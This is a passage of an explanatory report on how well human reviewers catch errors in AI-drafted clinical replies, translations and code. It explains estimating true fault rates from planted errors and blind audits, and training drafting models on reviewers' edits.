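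### The effort of objecting and the reviewer's attitude

The teachers had to judge a grade, while the crowdworkers in *Bias in the Loop* checked facts. Each of the 2,784 workers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure supposedly extracted by an AI appeared above each table, and the worker had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen all the figures. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

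Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, which lowered both the detection rate and the needless-edit rate. These effects nearly cancelled out: 68% of decisions were correct in the group that had to type, compared with 66% in the other. Such a rule would lower a company's correction rate even if its AI made as many errors as before.

Offering half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth made no clear difference to their accuracy. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best.

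Early experience didn't matter much either. Workers who saw three wrong figures in the first three tables did about as well on the remaining seven as workers who saw three correct ones. This is some evidence that a run of good drafts doesn't make people careless, but three tables is a very short run, and the fall among Anthropic's testers was largest after 50 prompts.

The workers' attitude to AI had a clearer effect. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation. The sceptics caught more of the errors. They also rejected more of the correct figures, but they were more accurate overall. Because the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, other differences between sceptics and enthusiasts may partly explain these results.

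The teachers seem to contradict this result. Most said they didn't want AI to grade, yet they deferred to it when it was harsh. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told the news site PsyPost (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

Both results can be true, because the crowdworker study compared sceptics with enthusiasts, while the main result for the teachers compares two labels across a mostly sceptical group. A group can be wary of AI and still defer to it, even if its most wary members defer the least. The teachers who thought less of the grader did correct more of the error when the suggested grade was too lenient.

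Experts can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found the same underweighting in a fact-checking experiment, but people also made less effort when the AI was confident. So a reviewer can be sceptical of AI in general and still check its confident answers less carefully, and most drafts sound confident, including the one that recommended ibuprofen.

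### Highlighting possible errors

Software can point reviewers to likely errors. Sarti and colleagues tested this with 24 professional translators, half working into Italian and half into Dutch. They all corrected machine translations of the same medical abstracts and social media posts. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the translations. One changed "no significant differences" to "significant differences", and another named the wrong enzyme.

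In each language, three translators worked without highlights and three with each of three kinds:

- words that at least two of three other translators had changed
- words the translation model was unsure about
- words that a separate model, trained to find translation errors, had marked

Other professionals then marked the errors left in a sample of the texts. The table shows the share of the text the translators changed, the number of major errors left in the sample, and the share of planted errors the translators corrected. The last column combines both languages.

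| Highlights | Italian: text changed | Italian: major errors left | Dutch: text changed | Dutch: major errors left | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19 | 14% | 24 | 44% |
| Other translators' changes | 12% | 6 | 10% | 32 | 63% |
| Model's own uncertainty | 13% | 42 | 11% | 18 | 60% |
| Error-finding model | 16% | 28 | 9% | 30 | 60% |

Highlights helped translators catch more of the planted errors, but the gain was limited. The highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 errors in both languages, yet translators still left 40% of those errors uncorrected. These highlights also covered 16% to 20% of the text, so most of them must have been on words with no planted error, which makes the correct ones easy to dismiss. Several translators complained that highlights were distracting or often didn't mark real mistakes.

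Comparing correction rates can give the wrong idea of which drafts were worse, as the columns for changed text show. Without highlights, the Dutch translators changed nearly three times as much text as the Italian translators, even though the unedited Dutch machine translations had fewer major errors in the sample (39, against 55 for Italian). After editing, the Italian translations had fewer major errors than the Dutch ones.

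Highlights reduced editing in Dutch but increased it in Italian. More editing didn't reliably mean fewer errors. Italian translators who saw highlights based on the model's uncertainty changed more than twice as much text as those without highlights, but left more than twice as many major errors.

The groups were very small, and the two languages had different judges, who may not have been equally strict. The difference between the languages was consistent across translators, so the researchers suggest that culture may affect how translators respond to highlights. A manager who introduced highlights and looked only at the edit rate would draw opposite conclusions in the two languages.

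### Errors that are hard to see

Whether reviewers correct an error can depend more on the kind of error than on anything else about the review. The crowdworkers in *Bias in the Loop* corrected 82% of the figures with a wrong digit, about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year of the table, and only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A worker can catch a wrong digit by comparing the AI's figure with the table, but a figure that breaks the rules matches the number in the table, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

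Most of the workers lacked the knowledge to catch those errors, which also led them to reject correct figures. Only 21% of workers accepted a correct figure in one table that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity. More time wouldn't necessarily have helped, because workers spent about as long on the decisions they got wrong as on those they got right.

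The translators' results were just as uneven. Without highlights, all six corrected a phrase that the researchers had added to one text, but none corrected any of three wrong acronyms in another. A translator comparing the two versions is more likely to notice an added phrase than a wrong acronym, which still looks like an acronym.

Highlights may also lead reviewers to overlook errors that aren't marked. The error-finding model didn't mark the added phrase in either language, and only three of the six translators who worked with its highlights corrected it. The other three may have relied on the highlights to show them where to look. Six people are too few to be sure, and translators in other groups did catch some errors that weren't highlighted for them.

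Omissions are especially hard for reviewers to catch. Only 5 of the 20 doctors in Biro and colleagues' study addressed the missed ketoacidosis. A draft about stomach viruses can be accurate in every sentence and still be dangerous for a child with ketoacidosis, so the doctor has to think of the diagnosis without a prompt from the text. *For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical notes, likewise says that reviewers of AI-written notes have to recognise what is missing.

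In an example from the same review, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that most speech recognition errors are wrong words, which often make no sense in their sentences. Reviewers may also have the recording or remember what was said, whereas a doctor checking a drafted reply to a patient has no original to compare it with.

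If a new version of the clinic's drafting tool stops misspelling drug names but still overlooks kidney disease, the doctors there will probably catch a smaller share of the faults in its drafts.

### Using these figures in another workplace

The clinic might borrow a detection rate from the most similar experiment, in which Biro and colleagues also studied doctors answering patients' messages. About 60% of those doctors edited each faulty draft in some way. If the clinic uses that figure and assumes that its own doctors needlessly edit 10% of sound drafts, a correction rate of 20% would imply a fault rate of 20%.

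But if 12 of 20 doctors edit a faulty draft, the true share of doctors who would edit it could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The clinic's fault rate could then be from 14% to 38%, even if its doctors, drafts and working conditions matched those in the experiment.

Conditions at the clinic will differ from those in the experiment. The clinic's doctors may answer 60 messages in an evening rather than 18, and faults may appear in far fewer than 22% of drafts. Anthropic's results suggest that both differences could lower detection. On the other hand, the doctors have real patients, some of whom they have known for years, and they can look up a patient's record. The model will also make its own mix of errors, and a change in that mix could affect detection as much as all the other differences combined.

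Some general patterns are more likely than the numbers to carry over to other settings. Reviewers will probably miss more errors when spotting them takes specialist knowledge, and object less often when objecting takes more work. The effect of long sessions is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one company's test. It is unclear whether highlights increase or decrease editing.

The artificial setting could also bias the results either way. People who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual, or less careful because no patient will be harmed. A clinic can't tell which effect is stronger without testing its own doctors, during their ordinary work, on the kinds of error its model makes.

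## Correcting the log with planted errors and blind audits

A clinic can measure how often its doctors catch errors by planting some in a few of the drafts they review. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way. The X-ray machine projects a stored image of a gun or a bomb onto the picture of a real bag, and the software records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require these tests, and that airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too much.

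The clinic can use the detection rate to estimate the fault rate from the correction rate. Experts can then check this estimate by judging a random sample of drafts.

### Planting realistic errors

A planted error is useful only if doctors are about as likely to catch it as a real one. Some airport test images have visual flaws or implausible scenes, which can reveal that they are tests. A planted mistake in a reply might stand out too, for example if its wording didn't match the rest of the draft.

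The clinic can avoid this by planting errors like those experts have already found in the tool's drafts. If the drafts often fail to account for kidney disease, the clinic can take a sound draft for a patient with kidney disease and change "avoid ibuprofen" to "you can take ibuprofen". A doctor who isn't taking the test should confirm that the altered draft is faulty by the clinic's definition.

The mix of errors matters as much as their realism. Suppose doctors catch 60% of wrong doses and 10% of missing warnings. If the clinic plants equal numbers of each, the doctors will catch 35% of the planted errors. But if a fifth of the tool's real faults are wrong doses and the rest are missing warnings, they will catch only 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% of the real faults. The clinic can plant errors in the real proportions, or plant equal numbers and weight the results to match.

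*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends that airports use a large, representative library of threats and pool enough data for a reliable analysis. A doctor who catches 2 of 10 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 6% to 51%, so ten errors per doctor are too few to identify who is careless. Planting ten errors for each of ten doctors gives a usable detection rate for the group.

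Planting errors can also change how people review. Airports plant fake threats partly to make screeners better at finding real ones. If a clinic planted an error in every fifth draft, its doctors would probably start to read more closely, and the measured detection rate would be higher than their rate in ordinary weeks. Planting an error in one of every hundred drafts is less likely to have this effect and still provides 100 tests over 10,000 drafts.

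### Keeping planted errors away from patients

The software must never send a planted draft, whatever the doctor does with it, because a doctor may improve the wording and leave the error in. It's safest to block these drafts in the system that sends the messages. If that system blocks any text with a hidden test label, a bug in the doctor's screen can't cause the error to be sent.

When the doctor presses "send", the software can record the decision, reveal the test and bring up the original draft, so that the patient still gets an answer. It should reveal the test immediately, because a doctor who believed the planted advice might repeat it on the phone. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a similar airport system. If a screener misses a planted threat, the system stops the conveyor belt and displays a message that the threat was fictional. The clinic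 should also leave urgent messages out of the test, and keep planted text out of patients' records, the correction rate and any training data.

Doctors should know beforehand that some drafts will contain planted errors, but not which ones. Secrecy might give a more natural result, but it would last only until the first planted error was revealed. The announcement may make doctors more careful, so the measured detection rate could be somewhat too high. Promising that nobody will face discipline over the results also helps, because worried doctors might edit every draft to be safe.

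Such a doctor would score perfectly on planted errors, so the clinic also needs drafts with no faults. Experts pick these out regardless of what the doctors did with them, and the share that the doctors edited or rejected is the needless-edit rate, *f*.

The clinic must count planted errors as "caught" by the same rule it uses to count corrections in the log. If the log treats any edit as a correction, then any edit to a draft with a planted error counts as a catch, even if the error remains. The clinic should separately record whether the doctor removed the error, since only that protects the patient.

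### Solving for the fault rate

Collecting the terms that contain *e* in the correction-rate equation, *c* = *s*·*e* + *f*·(1 − *e*), gives *c* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)·*e*, and therefore

*e* = (*c* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the clinic's log contains 10,000 drafts, and doctors corrected 5% of them. They edited or rejected 3% of sound drafts and caught 20 of 100 planted errors. The fault rate is then (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.20 − 0.03), or 11.8%, more than twice the correction rate.

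Epidemiologists call this formula the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A faulty draft corresponds to a person with the disease, and a correction to a positive result. The detection rate is the test's *sensitivity*, and 1 − *f* is its *specificity*, the share of healthy people who test negative. The affine correction that Vardasbi and colleagues developed for clicks has the same form.

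The estimated fault rate of 11.8% is imprecise. Doctors caught 20 of the 100 planted errors, so the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 13.3% to 28.9%. That uncertainty alone means the fault rate could be from about 7.7% to 19.4%. If the clinic planted 400 errors and doctors caught 80, the range would narrow to between 9.4% and 15%.

Uncertainty about *f* can affect the estimate even more, because the formula subtracts *f* from a correction rate that is only slightly larger. If the 3% came from 12 needless edits among 400 sound drafts, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.7% to 5.2%. At the upper end, needless edits would account for every correction in the log, and there might be no faulty drafts.

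*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a medical example with similar numbers. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections but also gave a positive result for 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error was large mainly because 32 uninfected people were too few to estimate the test's false-positive rate precisely.

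The same paper gives a formula that combines all three sources of uncertainty. In this report's symbols, for a log of *n* drafts, *m* planted errors and *r* sound drafts, the variance (the square of the standard error) of the estimated fault rate is about

[*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *s*(1 − *s*)*e*²/*m* + *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − *e*)²/*r*] / (*s* − *f*)²

With a log of 10,000 drafts, 100 planted errors and 400 sound drafts, the clinic's estimate has a standard error of 5.4 points. About two thirds of the variance comes from the sound drafts, a quarter from the planted errors and 6% from the log, so a longer log would barely improve the estimate. For a fixed total number of tests, the clinic would get the most precise estimate with about three sound drafts for every planted error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the same correction to AI models that grade other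 models' answers, also gives a method for choosing this ratio.

Doubling the standard error gives a rough 95% interval, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that such intervals perform poorly for the Rogan–Gladen estimator. A common alternative is the *bootstrap*, which recalculates the estimate many times from randomly redrawn data and takes the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this 10,000 times to correct an AI judge's decisions about which comments on scientific papers are similar, each time redrawing whole papers instead of single pairs of comments. A clinic could keep each doctor's decisions together when redrawing for the same reason, since one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other.

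### When the formula fails

If doctors are as likely to change a sound draft as a faulty one, *s* equals *f* and the correction rate contains no information about faults. The estimated fault rate becomes unstable well before *s* and *f* are equal. An error of half a percentage point in the correction rate moves the estimate by 2.9 points when *s* − *f* is 0.17, and by 25 points when it is 0.02. The difference may have been close to that small for Anthropic's testers late in their sessions.

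Some inputs give impossible fault rates. If the correction rate were 2% and *f* were 3%, for example, the fault rate would be −5.9%. Edwards and colleagues explain that the observed rate couldn't then have arisen from those values of *s* and *f*. An impossible fault rate is a sign that the clinic's test results may not apply to its log, although one slightly outside the possible range can also be due to chance.

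The clinic gets no such warning when the planted errors are too easy to catch. Suppose doctors catch 20% of the planted errors but only 10% of the real ones. The true fault rate is 0.02 / 0.07, or 28.6%, but the clinic still calculates 11.8%. Planting more errors of the same kind would narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

The same problem arises whenever someone measures *s* and *f* on one kind of item and applies them to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* estimated its AI judge's error rates from 164 pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers, but also applied the correction to pairs of human reviewers. The paper calls the assumption that the rates carry over "plausible but untested". A clinic can test its own version of this assumption by looking for real faults.

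### Auditing a random sample

In a *blind audit*, experts judge a random sample of drafts without seeing what the first reviewer did. They get the patient's message, the relevant record and the original draft, but not the final text, which might influence them. The sample has to include both accepted and corrected drafts.

Suppose experts audit 400 of the clinic's 10,000 drafts:

| | Doctor corrected it | Doctor accepted it | Total |
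|---|---|---|---|
| Experts call it faulty | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Experts call it sound | 6 | 352 | 358 |
| **Total** | **18** | **382** | **400** |

The simplest estimate of the fault rate uses only the experts' judgments. They found 42 faulty drafts in 400, which is 10.5%, plus or minus 3.0 percentage points.

The *difference estimator* also uses the log. In the sample, the fault rate was 10.5% and the correction rate was 4.5%, so the correction rate was 6 points too low. The correction rate in the whole log is 5%, and adding the 6 points gives 11%:

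estimated *e* = *c* in the whole log + (*e* in the audit − *c* in the audit)

This calculation doesn't need *s* or *f*. It works even if doctors are careless, fussy or both, because the audit measures the combined effect of their habits on the correction rate. The calculation relies only on random sampling and on the experts being right.

Machine learning researchers call the method *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) and use it to combine many predictions from a model with a few expert labels. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the method's basic formula for an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. In the clinic, the doctors' corrections take the place of the model's predictions.

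The log adds very little precision here. The margin of error is 2.9 points for the difference estimator and 3.0 for the audit alone, and auditing about 35 more drafts would have reduced it by the same amount. The margin depends on how often the experts and the doctors disagree, and they disagreed about 36 drafts, nearly as many as the 42 that were faulty. If the doctors had corrected 38 of the 42 faulty drafts and only 2 sound ones, the margin would have been 1.2 points, the same as for an audit of about 2,500 drafts without the log.

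A log full of stylistic edits can make the estimate worse. Suppose doctors had edited 80 of the 400 drafts, including only 20 of the faulty ones. The difference estimator's margin would then be 4.3 points, and the clinic would get a better estimate by ignoring the log.

A tuned version of the method avoids most of this risk by giving the log less weight when it is a poor guide. Its formula is

estimated *e* = *e* in the audit + λ × (*c* in the whole log − *c* in the audit)

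This is the difference estimator when λ = 1 and the estimate from the audit alone when λ = 0. The best λ is the covariance between faults and corrections divided by the variance of corrections. In the original example, λ is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 10.8%, plus or minus 2.8 points.

But the clinic also has to estimate λ from the audit, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that the tuned version tends to do worse than the audit alone when the correlation between the proxy labels (here, the doctors' corrections) and the true labels is below about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of audited items. With 400 audited drafts, that threshold is 0.05. The correlation in the example is 0.40, but it would be about 0.03 if a tenth of drafts were faulty and doctors corrected 5% of the faulty drafts and 3% of the others.

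### Why do both?

The audit also provides values for *s* and *f*. Doctors corrected 12 of the 42 faulty drafts (29%) and 6 of the 358 sound ones (1.7%). With these rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a fault rate of 12.4%, but with a margin of about 7 points. The formula uses the audit only to estimate *s* and *f* and leaves out its direct count of faulty drafts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples when both use the same random set of expert labels.

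So a clinic that can run a random audit should use it to estimate the fault rate. Planted errors are still better for studying detection, especially when faults are rare. If 1% of drafts were faulty, an audit of 400 drafts would find about four faulty ones, too few to show how often doctors catch them, let alone which kinds they miss or whether they miss more late in the day.

The audit can also show whether the planted errors were realistic. Doctors caught 29% of the real faults and 20% of the planted ones. With only 42 real faults, that gap could easily be due to chance. If they had caught only 2 of the 42, the clinic would have good reason to think its planted errors were too easy to catch.

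The 30 faulty drafts that doctors accepted are the most urgent finding. They suggest that about 750 of the 10,000 drafts went to patients with their faults uncorrected. The clinic should audit soon after the messages go out, while it can still contact the patients.

Experts also make mistakes, and neither method corrects for them. If the auditors miss a fifth of the faults and raise no false alarms, an estimate of 11% corresponds to a true rate of nearly 14%. Having two experts judge each draft separately helps show how much the estimate depends on who is judging.

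The clinic can get a more precise estimate from the same number of audits by concentrating on the drafts whose quality is hardest to predict. Mozer recommends *Neyman allocation*, an old rule from survey statistics that takes more items from groups where the errors vary more. Suppose medication questions make up 20% of messages and 35% of their drafts are faulty, compared with 5% of the other drafts, for an overall rate of 11%. The clinic would audit 142 medication drafts and 258 others, then weight each group by its true share of messages. With the experts' judgments alone, this lowers the margin of error from 3.1 points to 2.6.

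### Comparing two models

A clinic that only wants to know which of two models is better can assign them to messages at random and compare their correction rates, as long as *s* and *f* are the same for both. But the gap between the correction rates is only (*s* − *f*) times the gap between the fault rates, so it is much harder to detect.

Suppose one model has a fault rate of 12% and the other 8%. With *s* − *f* at 0.17, the correction rates are 5.04% and 4.36%, a difference of 0.68 points. The clinic needs about 15,000 drafts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If experts judged the drafts directly, about 900 per model would be enough.

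Using the 15,000 drafts may still take less extra work than judging 1,800, since the doctors are reviewing them anyway. Judging 1,800 drafts would take 540 hours at 18 minutes each, the pace of the nurse practitioners who assessed edits to hospital summaries. A large health system could collect 30,000 reviewed drafts quickly, but a small clinic might need years.

Comparing two models without measuring *s* and *f* separately for each can favor the wrong model if doctors are better at catching one model's faults than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a difference when AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the equivalent of *s* − *f* was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying the same error rates to both models led to the wrong one being rated more accurate, with high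 confidence.

A single audit of both models' drafts together doesn't correct the comparison between them. Mozer shows that a shared adjustment adds the same amount to each model's rate, so the difference between the rates doesn't change, however many drafts the experts judge. If the correction rates are 5% and 4% and the shared adjustment is 6 points, the estimates are 11% and 10%. But if the second model needs an adjustment of 9 points, its true fault rate is 13%, and it is the worse of the two.

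Each model therefore needs its own audit. Using the log can then slightly reduce the number of drafts to audit per model, from about 900 to about 830 in this example. Before relying on a shared correction, Fiedler recommends reporting *s* − *f* for each model and the difference between the models, with intervals. If the interval for the difference includes zero, that doesn't prove the models are alike, because a small audit gives a wide interval.

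### Withholding some drafts

None of these methods detects anchoring, because even a draft that experts find acceptable can lead a doctor to give different advice.

In *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. In 2023, GPT-4 invented 100 cancer cases, each with a question from the patient, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 of the questions in their own words, then edited GPT-4's replies to the same questions until they considered them fit to send. They didn't know who had written the replies, and in 31% of cases they thought a person had.

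The content of the edited replies resembled the drafts more than the doctors' own earlier answers. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' answers to tell patients to come in for an examination, and more likely to explain the condition or suggest what patients could do for themselves. When the doctors started from a draft, their agreement with each other about the content also rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

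Greater agreement is good if the drafts led doctors to better advice, but two doctors who start from the same text can also leave out the same thing. The doctors judged 58% of the drafts fit to send unedited and thought 7.1% could cause severe harm if sent that way, mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the problem was. These percentages are for a 2023 model and are out of date, but the influence of a draft on its editor may have changed less.

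The study can't separate anchoring from other explanations, because every doctor wrote first and edited second, and the instructions for the two tasks differed. But the doctors had already answered each question themselves, which should have made them less dependent on the draft.

Hu and colleagues describe a later study of 10,679 replies to real patients, in which Tai-Seale and colleagues compared 25 doctors who got AI drafts immediately with 27 who got them later and 70 who didn't get them. Doctors with drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies, but took about the same time to write them. In the examples, they kept the drafts' pleasantries and substantially changed the rest. Doctors sometimes sent replies shorter than the drafts, as in one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, where the draft had 103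 words and the reply had 59.

A clinic can measure how drafts affect doctors' advice by withholding the draft for a random 5% of messages, which doctors then answer from scratch. Because these messages are chosen at random, a consistent difference between their replies and the rest is due to the drafts.

The comparison should focus on decisions that matter, such as whether the reply tells the patient to come in. If doctors told patients to come in in 30% of replies written without a draft and 20% of those written with one, about 290 replies of each kind would give the clinic an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Withholding 5% of 10,000 drafts would provide 500 replies written without one. To find out which group got better advice, experts would have to judge the replies without knowing which began as drafts.

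Doctors who have used the tool for a year may have come to write replies like its drafts even when they work without it. The comparison would then understate how much the tool has changed their advice. The clinic can check by comparing these replies with ones from before it introduced the tool, although other things may have changed since then.

### Waiting to see what goes wrong

Later events can provide evidence without experts. For example, a software team can count how often it has to fix approved changes or *revert* them, which means undoing them after they have become part of the program.

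*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. By the end, AI had written about 90% of new pull requests. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests.

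The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, programmers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The revert rate is weaker evidence that human review was unnecessary. Automated review expanded from about 19% of pull requests to 84% over the same period and may have caught errors that people would otherwise have found. Many defects also don't lead to reverts, including code that works today but will be hard to maintain. And because a revert often undoes an older change, a rapid increase in new changes can lower the share of reverts even if the same proportion of changes fails.

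A clinic could count patients who write back confused, or who need treatment after following bad advice. But all such outcomes depend on the reviewers as well as the model. If corrections remove the faults, the rate of visible problems is

*v* × (1 − *s*) × *e*

where *v* is the chance that a fault that gets through leads to a problem someone notices. Suppose a model makes 100 faulty changes in 1,000, and half of those that get through cause visible problems. A team that catches 90% of them will see 5 problems, while a team that catches 20% will see 40. The model is the same, but it looks eight times as bad in the second team's records.

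Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. A court can find out whether a defendant fails to appear for trial only if a judge has released that person, and the detained defendants may well differ from those released. Likewise, a rejected draft never reaches a patient, so the clinic never learns whether it would have caused harm.

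Medicine has a related problem called *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when only some patients get the definitive diagnostic test. If a reply wrongly recommends ibuprofen, the clinic may learn of the damage only if someone later tests the patient's kidneys. Doctors are more likely to order that test for patients they already worry about, so *v* varies from patient to patient.

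D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that this is a particular difficulty when an organisation considers giving AI more independence, because its data come from the decision process it wants to change. The team that catches 90% of faults might conclude from the 5 problems it sees that review is no longer necessary. Without review, all 100 faults would get through, and the team would see 50 of them.

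Programmers can sometimes recover the missing outcomes by running a rejected change in a test environment, but a clinic can't send a rejected draft to see whether it harms the patient. It has to rely on experts' judgments of those drafts, which is another reason to include them in the random audit.

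## Training a model on edits and approvals

A few hundred expert judgments can correct a clinic's estimated fault rate, because the rate is a single number. Training data is harder to correct, because the model learns from every entry in the log separately and nobody has checked most of them.

### Three signals in one edit

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the setup that later research builds on. In each round, a model writes a draft for a task and a user edits it. The aim is to keep the edit distance between the drafts and the final texts, added up over all rounds, low.

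Gao and colleagues used edits to change the model's prompt rather than retrain the model. After each substantial edit, they had a language model describe the preference behind it, such as brief bullet points, and they added descriptions from similar past tasks to the prompt. With GPT-4 playing the user, this reduced editing by 73% for emails and by nearly a third for summaries. When three people took GPT-4's place and edited summaries, they left 60% unchanged, compared with 77% when the prompt contained the true preference. But the researchers had told these people which preference to apply, so the test doesn't show that people's own edits reveal what they want.

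Misra and colleagues use the same setup to retrain the model itself and point out that one edit provides three training signals. Let *x* be the patient's message and record, *y* the draft and *y*′ the final text. The model being trained gives a text the probability π(*y* | *x*), and the old model that wrote the drafts gave it π₀(*y* | *x*).

*Imitation* trains the model to write the final text. It maximises the average of

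log π(*y*′ | *x*)

*Preference learning* assumes that the reviewer changed *y* into *y*′ because *y*′ is better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), maximises the average of

log σ(β [log(π(*y*′ | *x*) / π₀(*y*′ | *x*)) − log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))])

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = ½. The expression grows as the new model makes the final text more probable, relative to the draft, than the old model did. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

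*Cost learning* treats the edit distance as a penalty. The developer first trains a separate model to predict the distance, *d*(*x*, *y*), from the message and the draft. The drafting model then writes new drafts, and training minimises the average of

*d*(*x*, *y*) + β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

Dr A changed "Yes, you can take ibuprofen" to "Please avoid ibuprofen". With imitation, the model learns to write the new sentence. With preference learning, it learns that the new sentence is better than the old one. With cost learning, it learns only that a draft like the original led to a lot of editing.

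The signals differ most on accepted drafts, where *y*′ = *y*. Imitation counts an accepted draft as a full example of good writing, so at a clinic with a correction rate of 5%, 9,500 of every 10,000 examples would be the old model's unedited drafts. In preference learning, the two terms in the brackets cancel, leaving log ½ whatever the model does, so an acceptance has no effect. In cost learning, an acceptance has a distance of zero, the best possible score.

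### What each signal needs

Misra and colleagues define the best model, π\*, as the one that minimises expected editing while staying reasonably close to the old model. They then make two assumptions about users. Let *q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) be the chance that a user changes *y* into *y*′. The first assumption is the *balance equation*:

*q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y*′) = π\*(*y*′ | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*)

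One assumption is that if the best model would write version A four times as often as version B, users are four times as likely to change B into A as to change A into B. Edits therefore tend towards the best text, though an individual edit can make the text worse. The other assumption is that the user has at least some chance γ of turning any draft into the best text in one edit.

Together, these assumptions imply that each review closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the texts and the best model's output. With γ = 0.2, one review closes at least a fifth of the gap, and five reviews in a row would close at least two thirds. But a log usually contains only one review of each draft. If that review leaves most of the gap, a model trained to imitate the reviewed texts reproduces the remaining gap, however much data is collected.

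Preference learning avoids this limit because it uses the direction of the edit and doesn't treat the final text as ideal. But it needs drafts and edits that cover the kinds of text the new model might write, and the poorer the coverage, the more data it needs.

Cost learning doesn't depend on either assumption about users, but the predicted distance may be badly wrong for drafts unlike those in the log. The theory therefore uses the largest distance consistent with the data. That is impractical to compute, and the researchers analysed this method without running it.

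They also tried two ways of combining signals. One adds the imitation and preference objectives together during training. The other trains several models and chooses between them during use. The software tracks each model's average edit distance, updating it after each draft the model writes. It mostly picks the model with the lowest average but sometimes tries one it has used less.

### Results with simulated users

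In the experiments, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts, and a larger one, Qwen3 32B, played the user. The user had hidden style preferences that depended on the type of document. A "strong" user enforced all of them in every edit, while a "weak" user enforced a random few. The researchers trained on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails and tested on 200 new tasks, always with the strong user. The table shows the edit distance in words, divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

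| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

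On summaries, imitation worked much as the theory predicts. It nearly halved the amount of editing when the model learned from strong users, but barely reduced it when the model learned from weak ones. Preference learning was the best single method for emails, but with strong users' summaries it made the model worse than no training. Models trained this way also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repeats.

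Combining the objectives gave by far the best summaries but didn't help with weak users' emails. Choosing between models didn't give the best result in any column, but it was never far behind. The pattern was similar when a different language model played the user in the test.

### How real reviewers differ

The weak user forgets preferences at random, so every preference still shows up in many edits, but real reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of error repeatedly. For example, none of the six translators who worked without highlights corrected any of the three wrong acronyms. If nobody corrects a certain fault, γ is zero for drafts that contain it, and no amount of data will teach the model to avoid it.

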